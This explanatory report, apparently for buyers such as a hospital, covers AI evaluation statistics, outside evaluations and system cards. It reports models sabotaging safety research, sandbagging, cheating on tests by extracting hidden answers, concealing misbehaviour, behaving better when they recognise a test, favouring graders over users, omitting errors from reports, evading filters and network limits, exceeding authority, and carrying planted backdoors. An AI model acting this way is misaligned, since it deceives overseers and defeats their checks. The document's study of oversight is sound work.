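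Even a thorough evaluation can run out of tasks difficult enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had managed in METR's earlier tests, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a little more evidence from Anthropic.

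A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous abilities, and an automated grader flagged 18 as even slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of those, the model found a way to exploit the scoring but decided not to use it. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results, though it described the check as lightweight.

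### How much a clean run proves

Now suppose the hospital tests *n* notes and finds no missing allergies. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

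| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean trials cannot rule out, with the usual degree of confidence, a failure rate high enough to cause 3,000 failures. They don't make that many failures likely, and the true rate could be zero. Testing alone is still a poor way to show that a disaster is extremely rare, because nobody can easily run and check three million realistic trials before each release.

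If the tester sees one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two failures it becomes about 6.3. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. In one version, the sabotage is already under way, and the testers see whether the model continues it. In AISI's tests, Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, or about 0.1%. Using 6.3 in the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4%.

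The rate for Mythos 5 was 13.6%. Anthropic released Mythos 5 less than two months before Opus 5, so the company's record would have been a poor guide to the difference between them. This is strong evidence for testing each model separately, at least for behaviour that changes this much between releases.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated trials often aren't. The roughly 3,200 sessions in Anthropic's behavioural audit came from about 1,600 scenarios, each run twice. If a model handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so a second run adds less information than a new scenario would. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. If the hospital ran 100 notes ten times each and *r* were 0.5, its 1,000 trials would be equivalent to about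 180 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to more than 1.6%. The hospital couldn't estimate *r* from a test with no failures, so it would do better to use 1,000 different notes.

The rule also assumes that the people or programs checking the answers catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the hospital should divide its bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.3% to 0.375%. Scoring errors can go unnoticed until after publication. Anthropic lowered a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more answers the model had reached in an unintended way. That correction was small, but three missed failures would matter a great deal to a hospital that had counted none.

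Even a perfectly scored test can mislead if its inputs differ from those in real use. Suppose the hospital tests only typed notes, but a tenth of the notes in daily use are scans of handwriting, and the model leaves out allergies in 5% of those. Even if it never fails on typed notes, it will fail on 0.5% of all notes, or 5,000 in a million, well above the assumed limit of 3,000. Attackers make this problem worse because they keep searching for inputs that cause failures, so an assessor can learn little about how well a model resists them from its failure rate on ordinary requests.

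### Setting conditions for expiry

The hospital's report should list the events after which the test result would no longer hold. These might include a new model version or system prompt, a different filter or fallback model, a change in the kinds of notes staff submit, or an omission reported in daily use. A fixed end date is also useful, in case nobody notices these events.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate how quickly different kinds of evidence go out of date. They give model tests a high rating, because ways of attacking and instructing models keep changing. Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, get a medium rating, and governance gets a low one because decision-making structures change less often. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual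 test of the latest model would be out of date for most of the year.

A test result for one model can sometimes carry over to a later one. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models it had already assessed. METR had found no changes critical to risk in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to access and do. It also estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. This measure, called the time horizon, was in line with the trend. Customers cannot see a model's training incentives, so they could not have made the same judgement from the product alone.

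New incidents can undermine an assessment even if nobody changes the model. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from misalignment in Opus 5 as very low. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

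### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An outside evaluation from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to get even one reliable number. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model with its Codex coding software and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

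METR started to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks, but the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

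| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

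METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but it was no longer an independent result from METR's own tests.

METR focused on what the model could do because it thought that limited ability, more than alignment, kept the risk of losing control of such models low. But it also saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found these disclosures partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report such obvious faults, it would probably notice more serious ones too. METR also credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, for monitoring the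 model's use inside the company, and for sharing incidents with METR.

METR acknowledged that, by this argument, it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that training had worked or that monitoring had stopped working. To tell which, an assessor would need to know how the developer had trained the model and what the developer's monitoring could detect. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish between the two, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

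The terms of access also limited the evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and usage credits.

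Other outside evaluations rely even more on the developer. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR reports in *Progress Report March* (2026) that, after working with several companies early that year, it came to prefer regular assessments of a whole company to judging one model at its release, at least for risks from misalignment.

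### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise a test because test scenarios often look artificial. If the model then behaves better than usual, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

The simplest way to look for test awareness is to read what the model writes. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time in AISI's main sabotage test, and 2.8% of the time in the version where sabotage was already under way. AISI attributed these low rates mainly to new methods for making the tests realistic. But when AISI asked models directly to tell real use from an imitation, Opus 5 was correct 95% of the time, Mythos 5 88% and the older Opus 4.7 72%. AISI therefore warned that good results might not carry over to real use, since a model may be able to recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it.

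Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity have found that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Becoming more cautious in 43% of tests would be a different problem from merely wording answers differently.

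A paired test can measure the effect. The tester runs the same task twice, changing one detail that affects whether it looks like a test, and compares the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with an artificial task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

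The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one artificial task, and the extra line might have worked partly as a reminder to follow the rules. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task whose scoring had flaws, so its low cheating rates on obvious traps were a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

Better tests can reduce the problem. Anthropic based some audit scenarios on real sessions inside the company, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. Outsiders rarely have such material unless the developer supplies it. The developer can also monitor real use, where a model should be less likely to treat its work as a test. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, it caught attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to services, in fewer than 0.01% of the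 answers it checked. That figure includes only what the monitors caught, and outsiders have to trust the company's count.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

A related problem begins in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to predict what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that learned one behaves identically to a model that learned the other, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

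*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's choices follow its grader's preferences or its users'. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one of two equally good ways to write some code, and users preferred the other. The second set reversed these preferences. If both copies chose the option their grader preferred, the grader's preferences had more influence on the model than the users' did.

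The parties' preferences had to conflict because, in early experiments where the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so that the copies would have nothing to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

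They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots increasingly sided with the grader. They also tested a conflict over honesty, in which the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

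These snapshots came from a run that aimed only to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests also mostly involved programming. Still, because the experiment compares snapshots from the same run, it is good evidence that this kind of training can strengthen the tendency.

A customer would find this fault very hard to notice. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is not enough to reveal it, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's preference and the users' wishes as a test and gave users what they wanted. The full method requires training the model further, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but need the developer's cooperation for most others.

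Inspecting a model's internal activity is another way to notice the problem. Anthropic examined an early snapshot of Opus 5 with a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. While checking expenses in one task, the model counted a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but left this out of the final report. The translated activity included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Such translations may be inaccurate, so they are more useful as leads to investigate than as proof of what caused the omission.

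The repair depends partly on knowing how the developer trained the model, especially whether training penalised suspicious reasoning, which could teach the model to hide it. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But because OpenAI supplied the answers, their value depended on the company's honesty and on how carefully it had checked.

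### Changes after the test

Claude Fable 5 provides another example of configuration drift. It returned to the market in July 2026 after an export ban, and users complained that it had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were the same but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.1 showed a similar effect. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the model's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A personal blog is weak evidence for what happened in July, but the explanation fits how Anthropic describes its filters.

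The hospital can look for drift by regularly running the same kind of test through an ordinary staff account. It would need about 430 notes each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% correct at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 notes, it would probably miss the fall. Using the same notes each time usually reduces the number needed. If an update reaches customers gradually, the test account may receive it later than most staff accounts.

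A better test can reveal drift, but only after the product has changed. The developer can announce changes in advance, keep an older version available or reverse a bad update. If the hospital cares more about avoiding a week of poor results than detecting one, it should ask for these commitments in its contract.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights themselves. Højmark and colleagues' experiment also shows how large the effect can be. Before fine-tuning, their late snapshot broke its promises at close to the 87% rate. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, it broke them only 9% of the time, even though none of the documents showed a model keeping a promise. Similar training on less benign documents could presumably make a model worse. Someone who fine-tunes a model on hospital letters should not assume that its earlier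 safety results still apply.

If the hospital runs an open-weight model, it can compare a cryptographic hash of the weights file with the hash in the test report. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the hospital can compare answers but cannot check the weights, so it needs the developer to confirm which version is running and any intermediary to disclose its fine-tuning. After a change, the model has to be tested again to find out how it behaves.

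### Hidden behaviour

Some faults may appear only in rare circumstances. If a model misbehaves whenever it sees a particular phrase, and that phrase occurs in one request in a million, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 0.1% chance of including it and will probably miss the fault.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have such hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment showed that it can survive safety training,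 but not how often it arises by accident.

Later work has made detection more promising for people with internal access. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers reading these models' internal activity could predict very accurately when the models were about to misbehave, but cautioned that a naturally occurring fault might look different. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of searching for a trigger without knowing where to look.

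Varied prompts and realistic scenarios can still help an outside tester. But a clean result gives the hospital little protection against a deliberately planted fault, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that ordinary testing is unlikely to include. The hospital would need to know who could alter the training data and weights, what records the developer keeps of those changes, and whether anyone has searched the model's internal activity for signs of such a fault.

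Developers have not solved the problem either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

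## Reading model cards and system cards

A hospital will probably read the developer's account of a product before testing it. Developers call this document a model card, or a system card when it covers the whole system, though they use both names loosely. The test results are evidence about the model, but the card is also evidence about the developer, who chose the tests, worded the conclusions and picked the publication date.

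### From a short form to 319 pages

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a short document giving its intended uses, its test data, and its performance both on average and for different groups of people. One example was a program that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender. The format suited this kind of program, which had one task and errors that were easy to count.

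Language models have no single task, and their developers also worry about deliberate misuse, so the documents grew longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some of the length is defensive. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that much of OpenAI's latest card has to be there "in case something goes wrong". Few customers will read 300 pages, so many will rely on the developer's own summary at the front.

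### Checking what the card covers

Readers first need to check whether the card describes the version in use. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that had used "Mythos" in place of "Fable". Anyone who had saved the original would have credited those results to the wrong product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. That change made any test of the original filters out of date.

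OpenAI often publishes an addendum when it updates a model, so a reader may need several documents to assess one product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and another for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. A model's card also may not cover other models with similar names. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

The reader can then separate what the developer measured from what it asks people to believe. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it found no critical jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable 5.1. This is a result, and its value depends on how hard people looked for jailbreaks. Anthropic also concludes that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is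 a judgement based on several results, and the company admits some uncertainty about it. The company says it hires crowd workers only through platforms that share its belief in fair pay. This is an assurance, which an auditor could check but someone reading the card cannot.

### Checking the numbers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a programming model, gives enough detail for a reader to question one of its claims. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, leaving out the rest because of technical problems. The model succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this as a sign of slightly greater consistency. But the difference is only about three runs out of 102. If the older model had as many runs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage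 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

The meaning of a percentage also depends on how success is counted. OpenAI measured how often the model would solve hacking puzzles at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle in 20% of attempts would pass by this measure about 93% of the time, since 1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 0.93. The measure makes sense for judging what an attacker who can keep trying could do, but it is a poor way to judge whether a hospital can rely on the model's first answer.

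Precise figures can rest on strong assumptions. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. OpenAI assumed that conversations would resemble those people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking, but a hospital's conversations may be different. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported results on deliberately difficult conversations and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Comparing the two cards' figures would therefore reveal little about which model behaves better.

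A reader should also check whether refusals lowered a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer fully 30% of the time, and OpenAI says this explains the model's apparent dip in ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Comparisons and unwelcome results

A developer can make a model look better or worse by choosing what to compare it with. Anthropic reports that in its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. A company that wanted good publicity could truthfully have reported only the comparison with Mythos 5.

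OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. The rate was 0% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI had already disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, so some of Astra's improvement may be a recovery from an earlier decline. The 0% also means little without the number of runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 50 runs with no violations would still allow a true rate of up to about 6%.

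Model cards and system cards are often most informative where they report unwelcome results. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. OpenAI was similarly unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed its thresholds on three hacking tests. OpenAI did not think this proved the model had "High" cybersecurity ability under its safety framework, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule the ability out.

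Anthropic's reasons are sensible, but a reader can fairly ask whether the company would also have dismissed a reassuring score from simulated people. OpenAI's approach is easier to check because a reader can follow it from the test results to the safeguards. It is also more cautious, but it restricts some models that may not need restricting.

### What outside testing adds

Developers often cite outside testers to support their conclusions, so it helps to know who the testers were, what they could see and whether they could publish freely. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. It adds that METR's external testing was consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk from automated AI research. METR's assessment is not fully independent confirmation because, as already described, it drew heavily on information from Anthropic.

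Some companies reveal less than others about their outside testers. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, collects AI companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI named several testers of its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes. Another company preferred not to name its outside testers. Readers can't check the quality of an anonymous tester's work, so they should give it little weight, even though it may be excellent.

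Finally, the reader should list what the card leaves out. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A hospital may not care about the model's size, but it should care about the training data if that data might include the notes it uses to test the model, because the model could then have memorised the answers.

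### Two cards from November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released their latest flagship models eight days apart. The table compares what their cards offer an outsider.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What the names cover | One model with two sets of safeguards | Two models, which OpenAI rates separately |
| Main conclusions | Below the second biology threshold; low risk from misalignment | Both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry; only Astra High for AI self-improvement |
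| Route from test to conclusion | Detailed results, but an unclear threshold in biology | Tests that inform a rating appear separately from additional ones |
| Use inside the company | A section on behaviour during pilot use | A section on internal deployment |

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the biology evidence from Anthropic's card. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete demanding research tasks with the model's help. In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

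An outsider can learn a lot from this, including how few people took part. Participants' opinions and graders' estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people working without the model would be. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Readers can see the trend, but they need that answer to check the decision.

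He disputes another decision, that Mythos 5.2 did not reach a threshold related to AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Outsiders could debate this only because the company's decision and METR's estimate were both public.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) distinguishes the tests it uses to assess each risk level from "additional informational assessments", which makes it harder to cherry-pick results to support a rating after the fact. The card also has a change log. The ratings, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarises, show why a customer should not treat Astra and Sol as interchangeable and how quickly a card can go out of date. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6's cybersecurity risk did not reach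 Critical, the highest level in its framework.

Both cards focus on severe risks and general ability, so for the hospital, neither can replace a test of whether the model leaves out drug allergies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Reading cards one at a time does not show what is normal for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. For example, a developer earns a point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

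The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their flagship models. The team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during this stage.

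| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM came first in 2025 with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Anthropic, Google and Amazon fell by six points or fewer.

The drop in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024 and made several others stricter. They also added four companies that all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to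 submit reports, down from 74% the year before. When a company does not take part, researchers may miss something it has published, and the company has no report in which to disclose anything new.

Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Such reversals are better evidence of a change in a company's attitude than a fall in its total score is.

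The index also supports some doubts that a careful reader would have about individual cards. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally published test results but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. One remedy is to use questions that have never been public, as OpenAI did for one of its biology tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, but then outsiders cannot inspect them.

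The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. The scores are a guide to each company's habits at the time, but a buyer in late 2026 would do better to use the indicators as a checklist for the current model's card.

### Late and missing cards

A card published after launch does not help the first customers. In 2025, three large developers released important models without a card, and they gave different explanations.

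Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But members of the public were already using the model, and calling it experimental did not make its mistakes less harmful.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason is somewhat persuasive for catastrophic risks, since a weaker model adds little danger if stronger ones are already available, but much less so for a customer who wants to know how often GPT-4.1 makes things up.

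xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders had to take this on trust until the card appeared.

Google, xAI and OpenAI all became more punctual. Google and xAI published cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November 2025. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on the day it launched the models, and it now issues cards or addenda even for small updates and specialised tools, though the omission of GPT-5.4 Pro shows that gaps remained in 2026. New laws also require some developers to publish safety information, so a punctual card is weaker evidence of a company's goodwill than it was in 2025.

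### What a full or thin card proves

A more detailed card doesn't mean the model is safer. Cards tend to get longer as models become more capable, because the developer has more dangers to investigate. Anthropic published detailed cards for both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, yet Mythos 5 continued the sabotage about a hundred times as often as Opus 5 in the UK institute's test. IBM's score of 95 means that customers can find out a great deal about its Granite model, not that the model gives good answers.

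A full card gives outsiders more chances to catch a mistake. They can redo the arithmetic on CVE-Bench or compare Anthropic's conclusions with METR's. A developer that publishes checkable claims is more likely to be proved wrong than one that publishes vague claims, so its willingness to publish them is modest evidence that it believes its own results.

A thin card is somewhat better evidence about the developer, but it can have innocent explanations. A small company may lack the staff to write more. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and companies that prepared their own scored considerably higher. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored only 26 and 32, but they publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test those models more thoroughly than they can test most closed ones.

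An assessor can calculate how much a thin card should change their view of its developer. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones publish full cards. The other 20% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones publish thin cards, so the chance that a thin card's developer is careful is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%, down from 50%. That drop would justify asking the company more questions, but not rejecting it outright.

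The result depends on how willing careful developers are to publish full cards. If fear of lawsuits cut the share who do from 80% to 55%, a thin card would lower the chance that a developer is careful only to 45/(45 + 50), or about 47%, so the assessor would learn almost nothing from it.

### The penalty for candour

This fear has some basis. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a risk that a company has documented but not fixed can damage it more than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids this problem. The candid company gains only limited trust from its voluntary disclosures because nobody verifies them.

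Bad publicity can have a similar effect. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people would find it harder to detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. Gonzales (2026), writing for the technology site eWeek, made this admission central to explaining why the model was controversial. The coverage was legitimate, and customers needed to know. But a rival with the same problem could have avoided such an article by not measuring monitorability or by not publishing the result.

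The penalty for publishing unflattering results is evidently not overwhelming, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept doing it. The three highest scorers in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Still, these companies may be disclosing less than they would without this penalty, and outsiders cannot see what they left out.

One response is to make disclosure mandatory. If every developer had to publish the same kinds of results, a company would no longer look worse than its competitors just for being candid. This would remove much of the competitive penalty for disclosure but not the legal one, since a plaintiff could use a mandatory admission as easily as a voluntary one. The rule would also have to specify which tests to run, so that companies could not avoid reporting problems by not testing for them.

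An outside verifier could examine sensitive evidence privately and publish only its conclusions, so that a company would get credit for good work without revealing every detail to its rivals. The public would depend on the verifier's competence and independence. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studied 13 organisations, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it considers no substitute for public information. A hospital with enough bargaining power can get some of the benefit of private disclosure by asking to see the relevant test results under a confidentiality agreement before signing a contract.

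## Scoring a developer on its public commitments

Model cards describe existing products, but developers also make promises about the future, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or guarding their weights against theft. In 2023, for example, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Outsiders can compare such promises with what a company later publishes, but most promises are worded too loosely to mark simply as kept or broken.

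### Turning a promise into a score

An assessor has to begin by splitting each promise into parts small enough to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split eight commitments into 30 indicators for all 16 companies. One commitment covered trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children, so the paper split it into four yes-or-no indicators.

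The next step is to decide what evidence earns a point. To get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and document that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection qualified. Salesforce cited its programme rewarding people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not say the programme covered its AI systems. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Crediting any constructive step makes scoring more consistent, but leaves harmful steps in the same area out of the score.

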